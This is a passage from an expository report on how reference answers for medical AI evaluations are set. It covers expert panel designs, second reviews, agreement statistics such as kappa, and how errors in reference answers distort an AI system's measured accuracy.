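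Joslyn and colleagues rightly call it circular to score the AI against a consensus that included its own reading. However, each radiologist's reading also counted towards the consensus used to score him or her. The design therefore inflates everyone's scores, but it may distort the comparison between the AI and the radiologists less. Scoring each reader against the consensus of the others would have avoided the problem. The AI's extra vote probably made little difference on clear-cut findings and more on difficult ones. The researchers classed findings as easy or difficult by how far all the readers, including the AI, disagreed, so this classification also depended partly on the AI.

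### From separate opinions to one answer

Kellerhuis and colleagues sort panels into four designs, according to whether the members first judge alone and what happens when they disagree.

| Design | Procedure | Share of 318 studies | Doctor-hours per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent votes | Members judge alone, and a fixed rule such as a majority combines their answers | 33% | 31 |
| Plenary discussion | Members discuss every case and try to agree | 27% | up to 74 |
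| Staged review | Members judge alone, then discuss only the cases on which they differ | 11% | 43 |
| Tie-breaker | Members judge alone, and another doctor decides the cases on which they differ | 8% | 22 |
| Unclear | | 21% | |

The hours are a rough calculation from the Dutch pilot, in which an expert took about 6 minutes to judge a case alone and the panel took over 8 minutes to discuss a disputed one. The calculation assumes panels of three doctors, or two plus a tie-breaker. It also assumes that two doctors disagree on 20 of the 100 cases, and three doctors on 30. The plenary figure is an upper limit because it allows as much discussion time for an easy case as for a disputed one. Real hospital charts would take far longer to read than the pilot's summaries.

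Full-panel discussion takes a lot of the doctors' time, but it lets members share details that others missed. In a private vote, if only the cardiologist notices that the patient gained four kilograms in a week, which suggests fluid retention, two colleagues can outvote her without learning why she disagreed. Discussion also lets a forceful member sway the others, and if nobody wrote down a diagnosis beforehand, the records will not show that this happened.

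Staged review reserves discussion for cases that seem to need it. But if all three members make the same mistake, nobody discusses the case and the mistake goes into the dataset. This is more likely in the tie-breaker design, since only two doctors have to make the same mistake.

For a yes-or-no question, calling in a third doctor only when the first two disagree gives the same answers as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. The researchers lose only the chance to learn whether the third doctor would have disagreed with the other two. The design works less well when doctors can name any disease, because the tie-breaker may name one that neither of the first two chose. Under the rule that Kellerhuis and colleagues describe, that disease becomes the reference answer even though only one doctor named it.

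How a panel breaks ties also matters. In *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children*, two or three paediatricians judged each child independently. When there were only two, the discharge diagnosis in the hospital record counted as the third vote. That diagnosis could therefore decide the case when one expert chose bacterial and the other viral, even though panels are used because the record may be wrong.

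Ranked lists offer a way to combine open-ended answers without a meeting. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* describes a method that first translates each doctor's wording into a shared medical vocabulary. A diagnosis then earns $1/r$ points from each doctor, where $r$ is its place on that doctor's list. Say three doctors consider the breathless woman. One lists heart failure, then pneumonia. Another lists pneumonia, then heart failure. The last lists a clot in the lung, then heart failure. Their first choices give a three-way tie, but the points do not:

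$$\text{heart failure: } 1+\tfrac12+\tfrac12=2, \qquad \text{pneumonia: } \tfrac12+1=1.5, \qquad \text{clot: } 1.$$

Heart failure wins because every doctor considered it likely. The method still can't bring out the reason behind a minority view.

The choice of design can change the answers a great deal. *Staged decision making was an attractive alternative to a plenary approach* (2015) compared three designs within a single study of heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways:

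| | Heart failure | COPD |
|---|---|---|
| Plenary discussion | 46% | 28% |
| Private diagnoses combined by a rule | 28% | 31% |
| Staged review | 43% | 28% |

The share of patients diagnosed with heart failure fell from 46% with plenary discussion to 28% when the doctors didn't talk to each other. The share diagnosed with COPD hardly changed, probably because that diagnosis relies heavily on a breathing test, whereas heart failure requires doctors to weigh several uncertain signs. The paper recommends staged review because it is quicker than plenary discussion and gives nearly the same answers. But the paper measures the other designs by how often they differ from the plenary answer, so its results can't show whether 46% or 28% is closer to the truth.

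### Does agreement mean accuracy?

In the Dutch pilot, discussion removed nearly all disagreement. The experts answered three questions about each patient: how severe the problem was, what caused it, and how it developed over two years. When they had the follow-up information, their average agreement was 52% before the meeting and 94% after it. Their average confidence was 85% both before and after.

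If the experts had persuaded one another with good arguments, their confidence would probably have risen. It didn't, which suggests that some of them simply gave way, though with only 11 patients this is weak evidence. The procedure also pushed them towards agreement. A facilitator aimed for full consensus and kept the discussion going with no time limit. To make consensus easier, the team let a mixture of Alzheimer's disease and vascular disease count as either one.

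To separate accuracy from conformity, researchers need to know what the patients really had. Alzforum's *Dementia Diagnosis* reports on an experiment by a team led by Matthew Gabel and Norman Foster, which used the files of 45 patients whose autopsies had confirmed either Alzheimer's disease or the less common frontotemporal dementia. There were two panels, one of six trainees and one of six experienced physicians. Members judged each patient privately, and each panel then discussed the case until its members agreed.

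Working from clinical reports alone, individual trainees were right about 70% of the time and individual experts close to 80%. Both panels were right 84% of the time. Discussion was 3.5 times as likely to improve a judgment as to worsen it, so agreement in this experiment reflected accuracy.

On brain scans, however, panels did no better than individuals. Both were right about 90% of the time, and panels sometimes did slightly worse. None of the panel members had experience reading these scans, and all had received the same short training. Gabel's explanation is that they reasoned alike and made the same mistakes, so they could correct few of each other's errors.

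The results from the clinical reports can be compared with what a simple vote would achieve. If six doctors are each right with probability $p$, make their errors independently and toss a coin when they split three against three, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=4}^{6}\binom{6}{k}p^k(1-p)^{6-k}+\tfrac12\binom{6}{3}p^3(1-p)^3 .$$

This gives 84% for $p=0.7$ and 94% for $p=0.8$. The trainee panel did about as well as six independent doctors could, and the expert panel fell ten percentage points short of that standard. Experienced doctors may share more habits of thought than trainees do, but 45 patients are too few to tell.

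Evidence on whether some members dominate panels comes mostly from interviews in related settings. *The process of developing evidence-based guidance in medicine and public health* reports that members of advisory groups writing medical guidance made twice as many comments about unequal contributions as about equal ones. The chairs, whose job was to give everyone a say, were more likely than other members to think that everyone had one. In *Medical residents' perceptions of group biases in medical decision making*, trainee doctors told interviewers that they held back their opinions once the consultant had decided. In *Exploring healthcare staff narratives to gain an in-depth understanding*, hospital and community staff in Ireland similarly said that senior physicians had the "final say".

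These reports describe how people felt about decisions on care or policy, and they don't show that rank has changed any reference answer. A panel of only senior doctors might also have less of a hierarchy, but the Dutch pilot showed a hint of the same problem. No expert felt unable to speak, yet one thought that members had contributed unequally to the discussion, and Handels and colleagues suspect the reason was the least experienced member's short career. Private judgments are an easy precaution. In the infection blood test study, the researchers hid the members' votes from one another to prevent group pressure and the influence of strong personalities.

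A second panel is another useful check. For *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of problems with the passage between the middle ear and the throat, six experts formed two panels of three. Both panels judged the same 20 patients, and the rest were divided between them. Agreement within a panel after a discussion is weak evidence for a diagnosis, because the discussion is meant to produce agreement. If two panels that never spoke to each other agree, the diagnosis doesn't depend on which experts were on the panel, though both panels could still share a mistaken belief common to their specialty.

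### Recording doubt

Datasets usually record only the panel's diagnosis, not whether it was obvious or decided by a two-to-one vote. Only 5% of the studies in the later review asked panel members how certain they were about each patient. Some of these studies used a scale from 1 to 10, and others used a percentage or categories such as "likely present".

Three studies of feverish or infected patients show other ways to handle doubtful cases. In *Bacterial vs viral etiology of fever*, three paediatricians voted independently. A unanimous vote classified an infection as "bacterial" or "viral", and a two-to-one vote classified it as "suspected bacterial" or "suspected viral". Cases with no majority, or where most of the experts were undecided, counted as indeterminate, and the researchers excluded them when calculating the test's performance. The blood-test study also let its panel answer "indeterminate",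 but in *Host biomarkers and combinatorial scores*, experts who had called a case indeterminate had to go back and choose between viral and bacterial.

Leaving out doubtful cases makes a test look better than it is, and Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against it. Suppose a panel agrees at once on 80 of 100 patients, and an AI system matches 76 of those diagnoses. The panel settles the other 20 by majority, and the system matches only 10 of them. It scores 86% on all the patients, but 95% if the researchers drop the disputed ones. Forcing the panel to choose keeps every patient in the count, but it makes a diagnosis that was almost a guess look firm.

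In *Dementia ascertainment in India and development of nation-specific cutoffs*, three clinicians rate each person separately from information that trained interviewers have collected, and a panel discusses the disagreements. If the panel still can't agree, the majority rating goes into the record flagged as disputed, so later users of the data can calculate results with and without the flagged cases. Earlier work found that the ratings matched an in-person clinical assessment 90.8% of the time.

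### Setting a treatment answer

Choosing the right treatment is harder for a panel than settling a diagnosis, because several treatments may be reasonable and the choice depends partly on what the patient wants. For cancer and other tumours, hospitals already make such decisions in tumour boards, which are regular meetings where specialists from several fields agree on a plan for each patient.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Interpreting MRI Reports and Recommending Treatment* (Sales, Gizaw and colleagues, 2025) used the decisions of such a board as reference answers. The study tested three AI models on 35 patients with vestibular schwannoma, a tumour on the nerve for hearing and balance. Doctors may operate on the tumour, use radiotherapy, or wait and repeat the scan.

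To set the reference diagnosis, a neuroradiologist read each scan, and a neurosurgeon then read it without seeing the first reading. They agreed on 34 of the 35 patients, and another neurosurgeon settled the remaining case. The reference treatment was the consensus of the hospital's own skull-base tumour board, which the researchers call the institutional gold standard.

GPT-4, the best of the models, named the tumour correctly in 34 patients but matched the board's treatment in only 20 (57%). Gemini matched it in 16 and Bing in 11. These models are now old, but the comparison has a limitation that would also apply to newer ones. The models received only the text of the MRI report, whereas a tumour board would normally also consider the patient's age, hearing, symptoms and wishes. A model could reason perfectly from the report and still differ from the board because it lacked a fact the board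 had.

When the models were asked whether they would recommend surgery, Gemini gave no answer in 6 of the 35 cases, citing insufficient information, and Bing gave none in 15. Giving no answer was arguably the best response available, but it earned no credit. GPT-4 answered every time and matched the board in 21 cases, compared with 18 for Bing and 16 for Gemini. If all the unanswered cases were counted as wrong, Bing matched the board in 18 of the 20 cases it answered, or 90%, compared with 60% for GPT-4.

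The board's decisions also come from a single hospital. Another board might have recommended surgery for fewer of the same patients, and the study didn't follow the patients to see whether the board had chosen well. If a model matches the board, it would have given the same advice as these specialists, which is useful to know but doesn't show that the advice was correct.

### What researchers must report

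*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends the STARD checklist to studies of AI and has 40 items. According to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows the guideline, 14 items are specific to AI and four are revised from older ones.

Several items concern the reference answers. As set out in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, researchers should report:

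- who labelled the data, with their background and level of experience, and whether they did so during the patient's care or afterwards
- the reference standard, in enough detail for others to repeat it, and the reason for choosing it
- whether the people who set the reference answers had access to clinical information and to the AI's results
- how the researchers handled indeterminate results

The checklist has no item specifically on how many doctors judged each case or how they settled disagreements, although a repeatable description would need both. Kellerhuis and colleagues want a dedicated extension for expert panels because the older STARD checklist gives little guidance on describing them. The checklist also depends on authors filling it in properly, and in the completed copy cited here, the entries on sample size and on the analysis of errors and bias are blank.

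Studies of AI products that read eye images have often left out how many people labelled the images. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined the evidence for 36 of these products that regulators in Europe, Australia or the United States had approved. Researchers had measured the products' diagnostic accuracy on 167 datasets. One person had labelled the images in 17% of these datasets, two people in 26%, and three or more in 25%. The studies didn't give the number for the remaining third or so. All of this work predates STARD-AI.

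Most of the studies described the graders, but often only by profession or with a phrase such as "trained graders". The graders typically looked at the same image as the AI, which was also a problem in the dental studies. When graders disagreed, in some studies they discussed the case or took a majority vote, and in others a senior clinician decided.

Some studies with a single grader rechecked only the images on which the grader and the AI disagreed, a practice known as discrepant review. This can correct some of the grader's mistakes, but it can only raise the AI's score or leave it unchanged, because the AI had already been marked wrong on all of those images. The studies did not recheck images that the grader and the AI had misread in the same way, so the AI's wrong answers on those still counted as correct.

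## What does an independent second review catch?

A second reviewer catches a mistake by disagreeing with it, so a mistake that both reviewers make goes unnoticed, as it does on panels that discuss only disputed cases. The number of mistakes caught therefore depends heavily on whether the two doctors tend to go wrong on the same patients.

### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose two doctors review the same cases to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart failure, and each gets 10% of them wrong. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other, both will be wrong on 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1). They will disagree on the 18% where exactly one of them is wrong, and both will be right on the other 81%.

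Real doctors' errors tend to fall on the same patients. Write $e$ for each doctor's error rate and $\rho$ for the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the doctors always go wrong together. Then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2+\rho\,e(1-e), \qquad P(\text{disagree}) = 2(1-\rho)\,e(1-e).$$

With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, both doctors are wrong on 3.7% of cases and they disagree on 12.6%. Their agreement rises from 82% to 87.4%, which makes them look more reliable, but nearly four times as many errors go unnoticed.

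In independent double review, two reviewers judge the same case without seeing each other's judgment. This can't make their errors statistically independent if they find the same cases hard. Suppose one case in ten is so misleading that each doctor gets it wrong 59% of the time, while each errs on only 4.5% of the rest. Each doctor's overall error rate is still about 10%, but their errors correlate at 0.3, even if they never speak to each other.

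When doctors can name any disease, a second review can catch some errors that it would miss on a yes-or-no question, where two doctors who are both wrong always agree. With an open-ended diagnosis, they may pick different wrong diseases, and the disagreement sends the case to adjudication. This helps least where one wrong answer is especially tempting, as pneumonia was for the breathless woman.

### What second readers find in practice

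Breast screening has some of the best data on second reviews, because many European programmes have two readers examine every mammogram and a biopsy can later confirm a cancer. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms, each examined by two readers who did not see each other's decisions. The first readers alone would have recalled 2,928 women for more tests and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer.

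The second readers found about 12% of all the cancers that screening detected, but also raised 530 false alarms. Their extra recalls were right less often than the first readers' recalls (13% against 21%), which makes sense because one expert had already cleared these women. For the same reason, a doctor who reviews hospital diagnoses may well raise more false objections than true ones. When the second reviewer objects, it is safer to send the case to a third doctor than to replace the first answer automatically.

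Second opinions help less when the evidence itself is ambiguous, because the second pathologist looks at the same slide and faces the same difficulty. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* compared several strategies on 240 skin lesions of types ranging from moles to melanoma. Results were best when specialists in skin pathology did every review and every lesion got a second opinion. Even so, second opinions did not substantially reduce misclassification, and no strategy much improved the diagnosis of the earliest melanomas.

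### Seeing the first opinion

In sequential review, the second reviewer can see the judgment being checked, as a senior doctor usually can when checking a junior's work. This has practical advantages. For example, a reviewer has to see what an abstractor wrote to check whether a blood result was left out of a case. But when the reviewer is checking a diagnosis, seeing the first answer can sway them toward it.

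*Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), a randomized trial led by Joann Elmore, measured this effect among pathologists who specialise in skin. Each participant first diagnosed 18 biopsies without seeing an earlier opinion. More than a year later, they received the same images again, this time with a diagnosis from another experienced specialist. According to Healio (2022), the trial involved 149 pathologists, 90 biopsies and 5,322 interpretations.

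Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) reports that dermatopathologists who saw an earlier diagnosis shifted their own towards it, whether it was more or less severe. They also moved away from diagnoses that had been correct. Most preferred to know the earlier opinion when giving a second one, and the effect was similar even among those who said that such opinions did not influence them. Hiding the first answer from reviewers is therefore better than asking them to ignore it.

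The same thing happens in routine work. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021), Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues analysed the screening of 1.12 million women in England. For about a third of the women, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second reader. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screen, the second reader also recalled her in 74.7% of cases when the decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. When the first reader had not recalled her, the second reader did so in about 2.3% of cases, whether or not the decision was hidden.

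When two readers in these clinics disagree about a mammogram, it goes to arbitration, where one or more further readers decide. If the second reader goes along with a recall, there is usually no arbitration. After arbitration, the clinics recalled 4.16% of women when the second reader could see the first decision and 3.96% when the reader couldn't. The cancer detection rates were 0.86% and 0.88%, too close to tell apart. Taken at face value, hiding the first decision avoided some needless recalls without missing more cancers.

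Some of that difference probably comes from the clinics, because first readers also recalled fewer women in the group where the second reader worked blind, and they made their decisions before the second reader did. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study of a programme without arbitration, where no further reader reviewed the women whom only one reader wanted to recall. Screening in that programme caught 83% of cancers when the second reader worked blind and 76% when the second reader could see the first decision.

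How far a second reader follows the first depends partly on their relative experience. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, examined 83,265 sets of mammograms from Scotland, where second readers start without seeing the first opinion but may choose to look at it. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were, and less often with those who were less experienced. This is similar to the deference to senior doctors that staff describe in meetings, though second readers don't have to speak up in front of a colleague.

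De Vries and colleagues found no link between how often a pair of readers agreed and how many cancers the pair detected. This is only mildly reassuring, because their data did not include cancers that appeared between screenings, the cases that would reveal a mistake by both readers.

### Sending on only the doubtful cases

A cheaper design uses one reviewer, who refers doubtful cases to a senior colleague. It can catch the reviewer's errors only in cases where he or she feels doubt. The table below uses invented figures and assumes that every doctor gets 10% of the cases he or she reads wrong. In the double-review designs, an additional doctor settles each disagreement. In the escalation design, the reviewer refers 20 cases, which include half of the errors. The correlation of 0.6 for sequential review is an assumed value that represents the influence of seeing the first reviewer's answer.

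| Design, for 100 cases | Readings needed | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|
| Single review | 100 | 10 |
| Single review with escalation | 120 | 7 |
| Sequential review, errors correlated at 0.6 | 207 | 7.1 |
| Independent double review, errors correlated at 0.3 | 213 | 5.0 |
| Independent double review, no correlation | 218 | 2.8 |

On these assumptions, a second reader who sees every first answer achieves about as much as escalation but takes far more work. The figures for the double designs are slightly too favorable, because cases on which two doctors disagree are harder than average and the third doctor will probably err on more than 10% of them.

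Escalation depends, though, on the reviewer's doubts tracking his or her errors. If the two were unrelated, the 20 cases would include only two wrong answers and the senior doctor would introduce about two new ones, so escalation would achieve nothing. There is some evidence that doubt does track error, because in the Dutch fainting study the clinic's confidence in a diagnosis helped predict whether the outside committee would change it. But the skin pathologists who denied being influenced were poor judges of their own thinking.

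A Polish primary care study used escalation to grade its answers. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested Doctorina, a commercial AI system that interviews patients by text, on 150 invented cases. Under the protocol, one resident physician was to grade each answer from Doctorina or a physician and refer uncertain judgments to a senior physician. Doctorina named the reference diagnosis in 82.0% of cases and the eight physicians in 57.0%.

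The team kept only the final rating for each of these answers, with no record of who rated what, which cases the evaluators referred or what the senior physician changed. No answer had two ratings to compare, so, as Nkansah and colleagues acknowledge, it is impossible to estimate how far the graders would have agreed. The evaluators could also see whether an answer came from Doctorina or from a physician, which matters more than usual because several of the paper's authors work for Doctorina. A 25-point gap is too large for random grading mistakes to explain, but a consistent preference among the graders is harder to rule out.

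The comparison with other AI models is weaker. Four different physicians graded those models' answers later, and one of them handled 104 of the 150 cases. Doctorina led the best of the other models by 3.3 percentage points, and slightly stricter grading by the second group could account for that. If both groups had graded even 30 answers from each set, the results would have shown whether one group was stricter.

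The reference answers in the same study received more review. The clinician who wrote each case and two other clinicians had to approve every field, and disputed fields were revised and reviewed again. Because the reviewers were approving an answer that had already been written, this was closer to sequential review than to three separate diagnoses. The process also continued until everyone approved, so, like a panel discussion that aims for consensus, it was bound to end in agreement.

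### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same answer. It is simple to understand, but careless reviewing can inflate it. If 95% of the diagnoses in a dataset are right, two reviewers who approve everything without reading it will agree 100% of the time and miss the 5% that are wrong.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_c$ that the reviewers would reach by chance if each kept his or her own proportion of yes and no answers but gave them at random:

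$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_c}{1-p_c}.$$

Suppose two doctors review 100 ward diagnoses and answer "yes, correct" or "no" to each. In both of the possible results below, they agree on 87% of the diagnoses. Of the 13 they disagree on, the first doctor says yes to seven and the second says yes to the other six.

| | Both yes | Both no | Split | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
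| Mostly correct diagnoses | 85 | 2 | 13 | 87% | 84% | 0.16 |
| Evenly mixed diagnoses | 43 | 44 | 13 | 87% | 50% | 0.74 |

In the top row, the first doctor says yes to 92 cases and the second to 91. Random answers in those proportions would agree on 84% of cases (0.92 × 0.91 + 0.08 × 0.09), so the doctors' 87% agreement is only slightly better than chance. In the bottom row, each doctor says yes about half the time. Random answers would then agree on 50% of cases, so the same 87% agreement is much better than chance.

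In the top row, at least one doctor objected to 15 diagnoses, but both objected to only two of them. If the review is meant to find wrong diagnoses, that is poor agreement on the part that matters. Researchers often dismiss a low kappa of this kind as a quirk of the statistic, but that only partly explains it. The doctors may still be competent, since 15 cases is very few to judge by. A sample with more wrong diagnoses would give a better idea.

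Gwet's AC1, an alternative statistic, estimates chance agreement differently and is much less sensitive to a lopsided mix of answers. It gives 0.85 for the top row and 0.74 for the bottom row, which reverses their order. Reporting both statistics is useful, but reporting the four counts behind them is more useful, because readers can calculate either statistic from the counts and also see that the doctors rarely objected to the same diagnosis.

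A few cases can also change kappa substantially. Nkansah and colleagues ran Doctorina twice on their 150 cases and checked whether its main diagnosis fell within an accepted set. The two runs had the same result in 141 cases (94.0% agreement), but kappa was only 0.153 because nearly every answer passed. When the team left out seven cases in which at least one run had failed for technical reasons, agreement rose to 98.6% and kappa to 0.493.

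When reviewers grade on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement. With linear weights on a scale from 0 to 5, a 4 from one reviewer and a 5 from the other count as 80% of a perfect match, while a 0 and a 5 count as no match.

None of these statistics can detect a shared mistake. In the earlier example, two doctors are each wrong 10% of the time. If half the patients have heart failure and the doctors make errors in both directions equally often, their kappa is 0.64 when their errors are independent. When the errors correlate at 0.3, kappa rises to 0.75, even though the share of cases both doctors get wrong also rises from 1% to 3.7%.

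### The Boston emergency study

A widely discussed comparison of AI with doctors relied on a pair of reviewers at two stages. Peter Brodeur and his colleagues published it in *Science* on 30 April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. In one experiment, OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, and two experienced internists each gave a second opinion on 76 real patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital.

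Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) had described the method in an earlier preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, which covered 79 patients. The team picked patients at random from those admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care during a two-week period. Two other attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) each independently read every patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and wrote down a final diagnosis. They then met to settle their differences.

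The o1 model, an older model called GPT-4o and the two internists were given much less information, only the notes from triage, when a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor; from the emergency doctor's assessment; and from admission. At each stage, they listed likely diagnoses, and the researchers kept at most five. The graders scored each list from 0 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a success and meant that the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, appeared anywhere on the list.

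The text of a critical letter to the journal, posted by allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, gives the published results for the first and last stages:

| | o1 | First internist | Second internist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Across 76 patients, o1's lead over the better internist was nine patients at triage and two at admission. The letter notes that the gap at admission is not statistically significant and concludes that the model's advantage shrinks as information accumulates. The content of the admission notes may also have narrowed the gap. According to the preprint, they included the admitting doctor's own assessment and plan, so o1 and the internists could all read what that doctor thought was wrong.

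To keep the graders from telling the AI's answers from the doctors', a program turned every answer into a plain ranked list and spelled out the abbreviations. An emergency physician compared 100 of the lists with the originals and found one error. When the two graders guessed who had written each list, both chose "can't tell" for about 84% of them, and the preprint concludes that the blinding worked.

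That is mostly fair, but one grader seems to have noticed something. He guessed correctly for 14.8% of the lists and answered "can't tell" for 83.5%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, he was right about nine times out of ten when he guessed. The other grader was usually wrong. The first grader's correct guesses cover too few lists to explain the result at triage, but they could matter for a gap of two patients.

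In the *Science* version, the two graders gave the same score to 54% of the lists, with a kappa of 0.51. This is presumably a weighted kappa, because an unweighted one could hardly reach 0.45 at that level of agreement with so many possible grades. Many of the disagreements were probably by a single point. A disagreement between 4 and 5 doesn't affect the results, but one between 3 and 4 determines whether the list counts as a success. The graders resolved their disagreements by discussion, so the published percentages depend on what they decided.

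Another experiment in the same paper had higher percent agreement than the emergency diagnoses but a lower kappa, so which grading looks more consistent depends on the measure. Two doctors graded the tests that an earlier version of the model proposed as the next step in difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They agreed on 87% of these test plans, but kappa was only 0.26. There were three possible grades, and in the preprint 87.5% of the plans received the highest and 1.5% the lowest. These figures are similar to those in the top row of the kappa table.

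In the preprint, the same two doctors, identified by their initials, set the final diagnoses and graded the lists. As in the South African hospital study, their grades are therefore not an independent check on their diagnoses. Hiding the source of each list doesn't solve this, because the graders still know what they decided earlier.

If the final diagnosis were wrong, the AI and the internists would both be graded against it, but the error would still favour whoever tended to think like the two graders. Having different doctors set the diagnosis and grade the answers would not correct the error, but a grader with no stake in the diagnosis might question it.

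The two doctors were also less independent than they appear. Neither saw the other's diagnosis at first, but both read a record that contained the treating team's conclusions. Each was in effect doing a sequential review of the ward diagnosis, with the same pull towards a visible answer as the skin pathologists. The preprint doesn't report how often the two doctors disagreed about the final diagnosis before they met. We would learn more about the reference answers from that figure than from the agreement on grades.

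Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, complains in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the paper doesn't analyse where, or for which patients, the model fails. A list of the failures could also help reviewers find wrong reference answers. If o1 and both internists all missed the final diagnosis despite having the full admission notes, the case might be very hard, or the final diagnosis might be wrong.

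### Keeping the reviewers who agree

Researchers can also raise agreement by choosing whose judgments to keep. Yoshimizu, Sakai and colleagues (2026) did this openly in *Development of a Deep-Learning Model for Automated Detection and Quantification of Bleeding*, a study of keyhole spine surgery. They built an AI model to mark bleeding in video from inside the wound, and asked five surgeons to outline the bleeding on the same 60 images as a reference.

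They measured agreement with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 when the outlines match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. The average over all pairs of surgeons was 0.66. The team then tested the model using only the outlines from the three surgeons who agreed best with one another, whose average was 0.78.

Choosing the three surgeons who agree most cannot lower the agreement score. Five surgeons can form ten groups of three, and the average agreement across those groups equals the average across all five surgeons. The best group therefore scores at least as high as the whole panel, and higher unless all ten groups score the same. A rise from 0.66 to 0.78 is not evidence that the three remaining surgeons see bleeding more accurately.

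The two surgeons who were dropped erred in opposite directions, if the other three are taken as correct. One saw no bleeding in 22% of the images where the three saw some, while the other saw bleeding in 57% of the images that the three considered clear. Blood mixes with the fluid used to rinse the wound, so its edges are unclear, and these two may just have used different thresholds for what counts as bleeding. Removing them left a reference that overstates how certain surgeons are.

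Yoshimizu and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that nobody can measure a model accurately against answers that vary too much, but they concede that it may have introduced "reference standard inflation bias". Their model's median Dice score against the three surgeons was 0.79, which they compare with the surgeons' own 0.78. The comparison would be fairer if it also included the model's score against the two surgeons they left out, whose outlines they already had.

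A team can have good reasons to exclude a reviewer, for example if the reviewer misunderstood the instructions or failed practice cases with known answers. These reasons don't depend on whether the reviewer agrees with the others, and the team can write them down before anyone sees the results.

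## How do wrong reference answers change an AI system's score?

Some reference answers are still wrong after careful panels and second reviews. These errors can raise or lower an AI system's score, or put a worse system ahead of a better one. The effect depends mainly on how the system answers the cases with wrong reference answers.

### When the errors are unrelated

Take 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have heart failure, so the prevalence is 20%. The reference standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It therefore finds 180 of the 200 ill patients and misses 20, and it clears 760 of the other 800 and wrongly gives 40 of them the diagnosis. A perfect AI system would then get these results:

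| | Reference answer: heart failure | Reference answer: no heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer: heart failure | 180 | 20 |
| AI answer: no heart failure | 40 | 760 |
| Total | 220 | 780 |

The system appears to have a sensitivity of 81.8% (180 of 220) and a specificity of 97.4% (760 of 780). All 60 of its apparent errors come from mistakes in the reference answers.

The same reasoning works for an imperfect system. Write $p$ for the prevalence, $Se$ and $Sp$ for the system's true sensitivity and specificity, and $Se_R$ and $Sp_R$ for those of the reference standard. The patients with a positive reference answer are a mixture of ill people whom the reference standard found, a share $p\,Se_R$ of everyone, and healthy people whom it mislabelled, a share $(1-p)(1-Sp_R)$. The system gives a positive answer for a fraction $Se$ of the first group and $1-Sp$ of the second. So

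$$\text{apparent sensitivity}=\frac{p\,Se_R\,Se+(1-p)(1-Sp_R)(1-Sp)}{p\,Se_R+(1-p)(1-Sp_R)},$$

$$\text{apparent specificity}=\frac{(1-p)\,Sp_R\,Sp+p\,(1-Se_R)(1-Se)}{(1-p)\,Sp_R+p\,(1-Se_R)}.$$

*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) gives both formulas in terms of patient counts. They hold only if the system's errors are independent of the reference standard's errors, both among ill patients and among healthy ones.

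When errors in the reference answers are unrelated to the system's own errors, apparent sensitivity is a weighted average of $Se$ and $1-Sp$. For any system that does better than guessing, $1-Sp$ is smaller than $Se$, so these reference errors can only lower apparent sensitivity. Similarly, they can only lower apparent specificity.

Reference errors lower measured sensitivity most when the disease is rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had heart failure, the same reference standard would correctly identify 18 of them and mislabel 49 healthy people as having it. The perfect system would then appear to have a sensitivity of 18 out of 67, or 27%. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a similar invented example in which a true sensitivity of 98% appears as 67.1%.

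Unrelated errors also shrink the gap between systems. If 15% of the reference answers to a yes-or-no question are wrong at random, a true lead of ten percentage points in accuracy is measured as seven. The better system stays ahead on overall accuracy, but not necessarily on sensitivity. In the earlier example with 20% prevalence, a system with 92% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have an apparent sensitivity of 75.5%, while a system with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity would have 76.4%. The second system scores higher because it raises more false alarms, and some of them count as correct where the reference answer is also wrongly positive.

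### When the AI system repeats the errors

If 15 of a test's 100 reference answers are wrong, an AI system that matches 83 of the 85 right answers and repeats 12 of the 15 wrong ones scores 95%. Its true accuracy is at most 86%. It reaches 86% only if it correctly diagnosed the other three cases, where the reference answers were also wrong. A perfect system would score 85%, and any higher score must include some repeated errors.

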